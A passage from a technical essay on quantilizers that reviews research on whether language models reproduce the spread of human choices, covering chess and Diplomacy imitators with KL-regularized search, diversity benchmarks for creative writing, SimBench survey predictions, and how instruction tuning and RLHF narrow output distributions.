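| Maia (closest version) | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, drawing from its move probabilities | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, most likely move for a 2500 player | 1799 | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie roughly matched players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. It gave away pieces in ways that strong players don't. Always playing the most likely move gained it about 120 rating points against the strongest opponents, but it was still far below their level.

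Adaptive search closed the gap by exploring possible continuations before each move, and more of them in positions where the program predicted that a person would think for longer. The program's rating against players rated 2500 rose by nearly 400 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 90% against the version without search. But its accuracy in matching human moves rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

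A small change in accuracy can accompany such a large change in strength because a few moves decide most games. Suppose an imitator plays exactly like a grandmaster except that one move in a hundred loses the queen. Its total variation distance (TV) from the grandmaster is only 0.01 per move, but it loses the queen in about a third of 40-move games.

These errors are the opposite of variance compression. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, while a network that makes one pass over the board often fails to identify which of several natural-looking moves is bad. Spreading probability over all of them then lowers its prediction loss. The network therefore plays bad moves more often than the strong players do, even though it learned from their games.

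### Search that stays close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed how search can correct an imitator while keeping its style. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on moves that seem promising or that the imitator gives a high probability. One setting controls how much weight the imitator gets. The table shows the share of human moves matched at different values of this setting, with 50 continuations explored per move.

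| Imitator | No search | Best setting | Lowest weight on the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professional games | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the models stronger and better at predicting human moves. Some settings that predicted human moves better than the imitator alone also beat it in over 90% of games. With some further processing, the search results also gave a lower average prediction loss on human moves, so the improvement extended beyond the top move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search lowered Maia's prediction accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but they used different settings. The last column shows how accuracy falls once search departs too far from the imitator.

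The gain was largest for the strongest players, which fits the idea that search adds calculation that the imitator lacks. This is encouraging for quantilizers in one respect, because if an imitator is worse than the people it imitates, moving away from it towards a higher score can bring an agent closer to how those people behave.

Jacob and colleagues then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and choose their moves simultaneously. In the no-press version players can't send messages, but they still have to cooperate, so understanding how people play matters more than it does in chess. Their method, piKL, chooses probabilities π(a) to maximize

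$$\sum_a \pi(a)u(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau),$$

where u is the expected score, τ is the imitator's distribution and λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving it. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the solution is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{u(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Like a quantilizer, piKL never takes an action to which the imitator gives no probability. It also limits how much more likely other actions can become. If the highest and lowest scores differ by D, no action becomes more than e^(D/λ) times as likely as it was under the imitator. With D = 1 and λ = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4, roughly the cap of a quantilizer with q = 0.135. But piKL uses the size of the scores, while a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions. If one bad action's score is far too high, it can therefore overcome piKL's penalty, but it doesn't change the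 quantilizer's cap.

With λ = 0.1, the piKL agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitator did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when playing against copies of the imitator. With a much weaker penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than search with no penalty. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, this version averaged 32.9% of the points, an agent that used a similar search method without the penalty averaged 31.3%, and the imitator averaged 7.9%. Agents that relied on reinforcement learning matched as few as 29.1% of human orders.

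All the search methods considered at most the imitator's 30 most likely actions for each player. Without the penalty, the agent was still much less like a person, because it ignored how likely each of those actions was. Restricting an agent to actions that people might take is therefore not enough to preserve human behaviour. A quantilizer preserves somewhat more of it, because it keeps the relative probabilities of the actions above its cutoff.

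Later work applied the same penalty during training as well as play, including in a no-press Diplomacy agent by Bakhtin and colleagues (2022). *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used several values of λ to represent players of different skill, and kept the original human imitator as the reference throughout. If each improved agent instead became the reference for the next, small departures from human play could accumulate without limit, as they do when a quantilizer repeatedly samples from its own output.

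### Why mild optimization worked

In chess and Go, the only objective is to win, so a score based on winning includes everything the designers care about. Even a rough estimate of who is ahead becomes more accurate when the program uses the actual rules to look a few moves further ahead. If the score instead counted captured pieces, search would favour winning a pawn even when that allowed checkmate, and selecting among human moves by that score would make such mistakes more common.

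Jacob and colleagues could also try several weights for the imitator, lose some games without serious harm, and keep the best setting. They could recognize it because they had hundreds of thousands of recorded human decisions to test it on. Without those records, they would have seen how often the agent won at each setting, but not at which settings it stopped playing like a person. An operator choosing q for an agent with access to a company's accounts would have far fewer comparable decisions to check and couldn't safely learn from repeated failures.

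The rules of chess also identify some non-human outputs. Allie gave illegal moves a total probability of about 0.2%, although Lichess doesn't let anyone play them. If a faulty score ranked those moves highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one about 20% of the time. Allie did worse in positions reached by random play, which people rarely see. When the king was in check in such a position, Allie's most likely move was illegal 3.4% of the time. A chess program can delete illegal moves before choosing, but nobody has comparable rules for deleting business plans that no person would write.

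## Ideas and creative writing

Nobody can list every possible story, slogan or research plan the way one can list legal chess moves or poll answers. Two people almost never write the same paragraph, so if researchers counted each exact text as a separate option, any two groups of human writers would appear to have a total variation distance (TV) of 1, and so would a model and a group of people. Researchers therefore have to decide when two different texts express the same idea before they can compare variety.

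### Measuring variety without a list of options

The usual method relies on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have almost nothing in common. The average over all pairs of responses measures how alike the whole pool is. However, similarity also rises when two texts merely share a topic, a language or a format.

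The average similarity between texts also may not show whether a pool contains the rare ideas that a quantilizer needs. Suppose that two texts score 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. If 50 of 100 texts contain one idea and the other 50 contain another, the average is about 0.8. It is also about 0.8 if 71 texts share one idea and the other 29 each have an idea of their own. A quantilizer would have two ideas to choose from in the first pool and 30 in the second.

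In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count distinct ideas instead. They treat two responses as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names doesn't count. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs of responses they had labelled by this rule, and it agreed with their labels on 79% of 100 further pairs. The score is the number of different ideas in ten responses, so it doesn't measure how often each idea appeared. Ten responses are also too few to find rare ideas.

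In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) look for repeated plot elements in stories. They cut a story off at several points, have a language model write new continuations from each point, and ask GPT-4 whether an element of the original plot reappears. The element's uniqueness is a weighted average of −log p over the cuts, where p is the share of continuations from each cut that contain the element and the earliest cuts get the most weight.

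One example is a very short story by Kafka in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Counting repeated words would miss much of this repetition, because the same event can be described in different words.

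But the absence of Kafka's ending is weak evidence, since most people asked to finish the story would probably have the policeman give directions too. The method has the same weakness when Xu and colleagues apply it to 100 stories. GPT-4 and Llama 3 often repeated their own plot elements and each other's but rarely recreated those of human writers. These results don't show how often other people would have written the same plot elements as those writers.

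Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare whole collections of text. Their method embeds thousands of human and model texts, sorts them all into clusters, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. The clusters serve as a list of options, so one can calculate KL divergences again. These could still be infinite if a cluster contained texts from only one side, so MAUVE compares both collections with mixtures of the two:

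$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q,$$

where P is the human distribution and Q the model's. KL(Q‖R) rises when the model writes things that people don't, and KL(P‖R) rises when it fails to write things that people do. MAUVE combines both errors, over all values of λ between 0 and 1, into one score, which is 1 when the distributions are identical.

The mixture keeps the score finite, but it also means that rare non-human outputs barely change the score. With λ = ½, a cluster that holds 0.1% of the model's texts and no human texts adds only 0.001 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0007 nats to KL(Q‖R). A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could draw every action from that cluster. The clusters may also be too coarse for judging plans, because a sensible plan and a copy of it with one disastrous step could easily fall in the same cluster.

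### Original answers, similar pools

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. The tests were to list creative uses for objects such as a fork, to write a chain of up to 20 words in which each followed from the last, and to name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different company. Originality in the table measures how far an answer departs from the prompt or from the participant's other words. The last two columns give the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between different participants' answers.

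| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much more alike. Some of this similarity comes from the format of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the gap shrank, but the distance between answers was still 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. Asking the models for bold, novel answers and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the distance between their answers from 0.459 to 0.576. Asking them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the first increase may not come from the request for creativity.

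*NoveltyBench* tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa, and drew ten responses to each at temperature 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers per prompt and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. One prompt asks for a roll of a 20-sided die, and ten rolls of a fair one would produce about eight different numbers on average. Larger models tended to repeat themselves more. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion.

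Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote the human answers in this benchmark themselves, with eight responses to each of 100 prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most of the models. They think this underestimates human variety because they all worked or studied at the same university. However, people building a test of variety may avoid obvious answers, which would make the estimate too high.

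Giving many distinct answers doesn't make a model human-like either. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, 6.74, but scored well below the smallest Gemma model on a measure that also took quality into account, so some of its variety probably came from bad answers.

### How alike different companies' models are

Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that drawing from several models instead of one adds less variety than one might hope. In a further test of creative uses, the average distance was 0.441 between five Llama models and 0.445 between models from different companies.

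Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied this on a larger scale. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100, and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

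Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but with the common setting top-p = 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, those that together make up 90% of the probability. Their results therefore don't describe the models' full distributions, and a quantilizer might need the part this setting removes.

The study also has no human answers for comparison. Pairs of responses to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues concede in the revised paper that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter baseline from pairs of the same models' responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two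 to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much of the original figure comes from the responses answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They had a language model label what each response compared time to. In 2,150 responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. In 750 new responses from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% compared it to a river. The rest used many rarer images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier.

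A quantilizer could use those rarer images if the model produced them as separate responses, but often it doesn't. In the new sample, 132 responses were lists of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared in a response that used a single metaphor. Of the 617 responses that did, 85.1% used the river. A quantilizer that ranks complete responses could select a list but not the best item in it.

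People have compared time to a river since ancient times, so a faithful imitator might often do so too. Neither study measured how many people would choose this metaphor, so we can't tell whether 80% or 90% is too often. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with human answers in several languages. It found that 245 of the 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than people did. People's answers had an average similarity of 65.7, while every pairing of model families scored at least 71.7. Only about three people answered each prompt, which is too few to learn much about rare answers, but the comparison with people makes this better evidence of excess similarity than *Artificial Hivemind* provides.

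In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people and models wrote word associations and completed sentences. With a high temperature and a special prompt, Gemini 2.5 gave more varied word associations than people did, as measured by entropy. People's answers had the highest entropy in both sentence tasks.

A model's associations can have higher entropy without matching human ones more closely, because the human associations combined a broad vocabulary with some favourites that many people shared. According to the study, a model can also use its words more evenly than other models do and still produce fewer rare or one-off terms. Such a model would look varied on average but lack the unusual answers that a quantilizer with a small q might select.

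*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that the kind of model matters more. It reports that pretrained models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their instruction-tuned counterparts, and claims that the pretrained models capture the diversity of human speakers. Nearly all the models in the other comparisons were post-trained, so those results can't rule this out.

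### Regenerating human text

A researcher can also have a model write its own versions of human texts, so that every model text has a human original. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) did this for millions of texts with instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models. The models continued Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news articles from the first 180. For ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, they were given only the question.

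Ju and colleagues then measured reading difficulty, the number of different grammatical relations and phrase types in a sentence, how deeply phrases were nested, and how much of a sentence's structure branched to the left, as when a whole clause serves as the subject. The regenerated texts varied less than the originals on every measure in all three kinds of writing, except for nesting depth in ELI5. On most measures where the originals had a long tail of very complex sentences, those sentences also became less common.

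The table shows two of the readability scores. The Flesch–Kincaid grade depends on sentence length and word length. The Spache formula combines sentence length with the share of words that young children know, so it is one of the few measures here that depend on vocabulary.

| Text | Average Flesch–Kincaid grade | Standard deviation of grade | Standard deviation of Spache score |
|---|---|---|---|
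| News, original | 12.6 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| News, Llama 3.3 70B | 13.8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia, original | 10.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 70B | 12.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The news figures probably exaggerate the loss. Ju and colleagues calculated readability before cleaning the texts, so stray lists and broken formatting may account for some of the original spread. The regenerated articles were also longer, and averages over longer texts vary less. Article length doesn't affect the measures of single sentences in this way, but their spread narrowed too. The prompts may have contributed to the narrowing by asking for well-structured, informative articles of a minimum length.

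Wikipedia articles, which are fairly complex, became more complex, while the simple ELI5 answers mostly became simpler, so the averages did not move towards one neutral style. The models seem to have exaggerated what is typical of each kind of writing, much as simulated survey respondents exaggerated what is typical of their group. They also added things the originals lacked, such as essay-like conclusions in encyclopedia articles and quotations attributed to famous people in news articles. Grammar has little to do with whether a plan is safe, but the experiment shows that a model's writing can be less varied than people's even when a real human opening fixes the topic and style.

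### One author or a crowd

It may be unfair to compare one model with many people. Drawing 50 responses from one model resembles asking one author the same question 50 times, and an author would also repeat favourite images and plots. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* notes that its similarity scores for a single model come from repeated samples, while its human scores come from different people. Asking one person repeatedly wouldn't fix this mismatch, because people remember their earlier answers and may try something different.

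The objection holds when the base distribution should represent one trusted person. For example, a hospital might build a quantilizer whose base distribution imitates its best planner, who would write nearly the same plan every time. A model that always writes that plan imitates the planner faithfully, but comparing it with 100 other planners would make its consistency look like an error.

When the base distribution should cover what competent people in general might do, a model should be compared with a crowd, and one that returns a single planner's favourite 100 times imitates the crowd poorly. The crowd is also the right comparison for most prompts in these studies, because they don't specify an author.

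The objection also doesn't explain why different companies' models are so alike. Wenger and Kenett compared each model's answers with those of other models, and each person's with those of other people. If the seven models resembled seven different authors, their answers should have differed about as much as people's do. They differed less, so together the models look more like a single author who doesn't exist. The hospital can trust its planner because of her record, but no real person's record supports the answers these models share.

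### Writing with a model's help

Other experiments compare the work of people who write with a model's help to that of people who write without it. Wenger and Kenett cite Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, as the typical example. Writers who used a GPT model produced more creative stories than people working alone, but their stories were also more similar to one another.

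Xu and colleagues describe two related results. In *Homogenization effects of large language models on human creative ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that each person's ideas were as varied with a model's help as without it, but that different people's ideas overlapped more. In *Does writing with language models reduce content diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that a group's argumentative essays also became less varied when its members wrote with an instruction-tuned model, a loss that a writer could easily miss by looking only at her own work.

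A quantilizer can do worse when a model improves the average piece of writing but makes the pieces more alike. Suppose ten people write plans that score between 3 and 9, with an average of 6. A model then suggests the same plan to all of them, which scores 7, and they all adopt it. The average rises from 6 to 7, which helps someone who needs one decent plan. But the best available score falls from 9 to 7, so a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth does worse.

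These experiments matter for imitation because future imitators will be trained on people's writing. If many people write with similar models, the text they publish will be less varied, and even a perfect imitator will learn the narrower distribution. Suppose 1% of people would propose an unusual idea, but half of the training text comes from a model that never does. An exact imitator of the mixture would propose it 0.5% of the time. If that idea scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would always choose it when sampling from the human distribution, but only half the time when sampling from the imitator's.

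Researchers already have trouble collecting answers that people wrote themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small sample of human responses to three prompts, then left it out of their results because they suspected that models had written most of it. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their 114 participants as possible bots. They compared the remaining answers with ones that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots were widely used, and found roughly similar variety. But older answers in public datasets may be part of a model's training text. The model might then match them from memory, which wouldn't show that it can imitate people on anything new.

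Text that people write with a model's help is still human behaviour in one sense, since a person chose to publish it. An operator can learn more from that choice if the person checked the text carefully. The case for a human base distribution rests on long experience of how people act when they make their own plans. A plan that a model drafted and a manager approved without reading is much weaker evidence of human judgement, even if it appears in the training data under the manager's name.

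## What instruction tuning and RLHF do to the distribution

Most of the models that gave narrow answers in surveys, games and creative writing were post-trained. This doesn't prove that post-training narrowed their answers, because these models also differed from older pretrained models such as GPT-3 in size and training text. A better test compares a post-trained model with its own pretrained version. Researchers can do this when developers release the weights of both.

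### A common test for 45 models

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model predicts what share of a stated group of people chose each answer to a multiple-choice question. The questions come from 20 existing datasets, converted into a single format, and the participants came from more than 130 countries. Some questions ask people what they would do, such as which of two lotteries they would play or whether they would divert a runaway train. Others ask them to describe themselves, judge something such as a joke, or answer a factual question.

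The score compares the model's error with the error of an even guess, which gives every answer the same probability. If P is the human distribution, Q the model's and U the even guess, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, an even guess scores 0, and anything worse than the even guess scores below 0. Suppose people split 60/30/10 across three answers. The even guess has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.27 from them. A model that predicts 50/30/20 has a TV of 0.10 and scores 62.5. A model that predicts 90/8/2 has a TV of 0.30 and scores −12.5, even though it ranks the answers correctly. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even guess's average TV over the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people are evenly split.

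Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80. Its average total variation distance was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the even guess. Ten models scored below zero. Extra reasoning made little difference, and Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason at length before answering.

The leading models were best at predicting attitudes and self-descriptions, and worse at predicting choices between lotteries and responses to moral dilemmas. They often did worse than guessing that every answer was equally common when predicting how funny people found jokes, how many believed in conspiracies, and how people answered a questionnaire about manipulating others. This is unfortunate for quantilizers because they need a distribution of choices, and their operators would particularly want to know how common manipulation is. Hu and colleagues suspect that post-training suppresses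 such answers, but the breakdown can't confirm this because it covers only the top five models, all post-trained.

The leading models also scored lower when they had to predict the answers of a specific group instead of a whole population. The average drop ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude with extra reasoning. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious people were (9.9 points), followed by politics (5.0) and religious affiliation (4.8), and smallest for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

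### When people agree and when they don't

Post-training helped the larger models and harmed the smaller ones, as these SimBench scores show.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |

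The effect of post-training depends strongly on how much people disagree, which the averages don't show. Hu and colleagues divided the entropy of each question's human answers by its maximum, so that 0 means everyone agreed and 1 means an even split. They grouped the questions by this measure and calculated how much post-training changed the score in 13 pairs of models. The correlation between disagreement and the gain from post-training was −0.942. Where people largely agreed, post-training added up to 40 points. The gain disappeared at about 0.8 on the disagreement measure, and above that post-training lowered the score.

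An entropy of 0.8 isn't unusual. A yes/no question reaches it when about a quarter of people are in the minority, and the 60/30/10 split is slightly above it. The correlation is so high partly because it is calculated from averages over many questions. In a regression on individual questions, disagreement, dataset and model together explained only about 17% of the variation in TV.

The pretrained models may also do better on divisive questions because an even guess is almost right when people are almost evenly split. Overall, these models scored little better than an even guess, and a model that ignored the question and always guessed evenly would score better as disagreement rose. The crossover is therefore good evidence that post-training makes models too confident on divisive questions, but weak evidence that pretrained models know how opinion divides.

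Hu and colleagues also tried to separate the helpful and harmful effects of post-training, which raised the score by 4.72 points on average. Post-training lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by about 0.11. Each additional unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so the drop implies a loss of 1.74 points from narrower predictions. That leaves a gain of 6.46 points from everything else, which they attribute mainly to better instruction following.

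Hu and colleagues read the pretrained models' predictions from next-token probabilities but asked the post-trained models to write down percentages, so the 6.46 points also include the benefit of changing the method. When they read token probabilities from post-trained models too, every model they tested scored much lower, often far below zero. Asking for percentages is reasonable in a test of what information a model has about people. But it overstates how suitable post-trained models are as sources for a quantilizer, which needs the model to produce the answers in the right proportions.

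The comparison with Centaur, the Llama model trained on psychology experiments, has the same problem. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.21, Centaur 8.54 and the ordinary post-trained version 16.56. But Centaur's score is for its token probabilities, from which one could sample answers directly, while the post-trained version's score is for percentages it wrote out. Centaur did better as human disagreement increased, and the post-trained version did best where people agreed. Minitaur, a much smaller model made the same way as Centaur, scored 14.50, so this kind of training did not benefit from size as general post-training did.

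Models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) may well describe people better. Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. This correlation doesn't show whether later models also draw answers better.

### One draw at a time

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. When asked to choose 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it always chose 1. On each of six target distributions like these, a single answer made up at least 94% of the responses. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of attempts,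 and when told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts.

Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum OpenAI allows, would not have fixed this. For the 70/30 target, the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities should differ by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. They differed by almost 15, so restoring the right split would take a temperature of about 17.

A person told to choose A 70% of the time might also choose A every time, so these tests don't directly show how well a model imitates people. They are useful because the correct distribution is known exactly, which makes the effect of each training stage easy to see. Jang and colleagues used five target distributions and averaged the TV between each target and the model's answers.

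| Model and training | Average TV from target |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, pretrained | 0.236 |
| after instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| after training on preferences | 0.411 |
| after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 0.203 |
| with further pretraining, mostly on code | 0.168 |
| post-trained | 0.540 |

OLMo 2 got worse at every stage, but because each stage builds on the last, its figures can't show what preference training would have done on its own. The Qwen comparison suggests that more training isn't harmful in itself, since the version trained on trillions more tokens without instructions was slightly better at drawing answers than the original. The damage doesn't require RLHF either, since Mistral 7B's average TV rose from 0.20 to 0.45 after post-training that had no RLHF stage.

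Jang and colleagues gave the pretrained models three worked examples, because these models often fail to follow a bare instruction, but gave the post-trained models only the request. To remove this confound, they kept the prompt the same and changed only the weights. They subtracted a model's pretrained weights from its post-trained weights and added a fraction of the difference back to the pretrained model. For Qwen2.5, TV rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it. It reached 0.519 with 125%, which takes the model beyond the version its developer released. This is the clearest evidence that the change in weights causes the narrowing.

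The pretrained models were not reliable either. All three in the main comparison had a TV above 0.20 on both targets with five unequal probabilities, and Llama 3.1 8B matched a 70/30 split better after post-training than before. These before-and-after tests used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Among larger post-trained models, GPT-5.4 was less uniform than GPT-4o, and its most common answer made up between 46% and 94.5% of responses, depending on the target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer at least 95% of the time on every target. These differences suggest that the amount of narrowing depends on how a developer trains its models.

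### Describing opinions and expressing them

Jang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with human data on 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA. In the usual way of simulating a survey, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, each described by six demographic traits. The TV between the pooled answers and the Pew polls was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead estimated the percentages for the whole population in a single call, the TV was 0.22.

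The cause of the difference is probably repetition. In a further test, GPT-4o answered the same question 50 times as the same simulated person, for 100 combinations of person and question. In 57 of them, all 50 answers were identical. The wrong choice of simulated people doesn't explain the difference, because using the traits of the people who had answered each question left TV at 0.48, statistically indistinguishable from the original result. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain it either, because pooled answers were still worse than descriptions on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described least accurately (TV of 0.49 against 0.34).

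*Verbalized Sampling*, a method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, also prompts a model to write out probabilities. On the same questions, its TV was 0.23, about the same as for the simple description.

For tasks with no list of options, asking for many answers at once and drawing one at random seems more promising. On the artificial targets, GPT-4o's lists of 20 answers had an average TV of 0.03. But Jang and colleagues found that the model wrote nearly the same sequence each time instead of making 20 independent choices. A plan that one person in 1,000 would propose should appear in about one list in 50, whereas if the model always writes the same list, the plan appears in every list or in none.

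When a simulation needs a separate answer from each person, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt by shuffling the answer options, rephrasing the question and moving the description of the person. This lowered TV from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. It resembles the suggestion to get a spread of actions from one trusted person by reordering the options or presenting them differently.

Two results suggest that the improvement was more than noise, although almost any added variety would reduce the TV of a model that keeps repeating itself. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words produced about an eighth of the improvement, and the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Still, the new answers come from the model's sensitivity to wording, and nobody has shown that people would respond to the same changes in the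 same way.

Rephrasing also made answers more varied on five open-ended questions, such as what job a person has or which news source they use most. Entropy rose by 0.98 nats on average across four models, though it fell in a few cases where the answers were already very varied. These tests had no human answers for comparison, so they don't show whether the more varied answers were also more realistic.

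### Why training on rewards narrows a distribution

In RLHF, a reward r(y) estimates how much raters will like a response y, and a KL penalty of strength β usually keeps the model close to π₀, its distribution before this training. This is the problem that the Diplomacy program piKL solves, with the raters' approval in place of the expected score, so the best distribution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

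If raters like one response more than another by an amount d, training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by e^(d/β). With d = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 148, which turns an even split into 99.3% and 0.7%. A mild preference that raters share can therefore nearly eliminate an answer that half of people would give.

Raters might also prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose familiarity adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward, where α is the strength of this preference, and s(y) is the rest of the reward. Substituting this into the solution gives

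$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

The pretrained probabilities are now raised to a power above 1, so common answers gain on rarer ones even when they are no better. Take three equally good answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and let α equal β, which makes the power 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. For answers one token long, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect.

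Rare answers lose far more of their probability. If one person in 1,000 gives a fourth answer, squaring and renormalizing reduces its probability to about two in a million. If that answer scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would always choose it when sampling from the human distribution, but only about 0.2% of the time when sampling from the squared one.

But squaring the probabilities is much too weak to explain GPT-4o's behaviour on the artificial targets. If the model reproduced the 70/30 split correctly before post-training, the power would have to be about 17 rather than 2. Raters' preferences for particular answers could account for more of the narrowing, but rewards can't explain why OLMo 2 and Mistral got worse after instruction tuning alone. Instruction tuning uses the same kind of prediction loss as pretraining, so a model should learn whatever variety its examples contain.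 The examples may contain little variety, for instance if each request comes with one carefully written response and the writers all follow the same guidelines.

Hu and colleagues emphasize that pretraining minimizes a KL divergence that favours covering everything people say, while RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, which favours concentrating on one highly rated kind of answer. This difference matters only to the extent that the model fails to match its target exactly, because both divergences are lowest at an exact match. Even an ideal model would lose variety, because the target π* in the derivation above is already narrower than the pretrained distribution.

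### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of the variety that post-training removes may be useless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss comes largely from filtering out poor content and combining several answers into one. For example, a pretrained model asked how to sleep better might recommend less caffeine in one response, a darker room in another, and a particular brand of mattress in a third. A post-trained model might leave out the mattress brand and give the other two pieces of advice every time, so its responses would vary less without losing anything useful.

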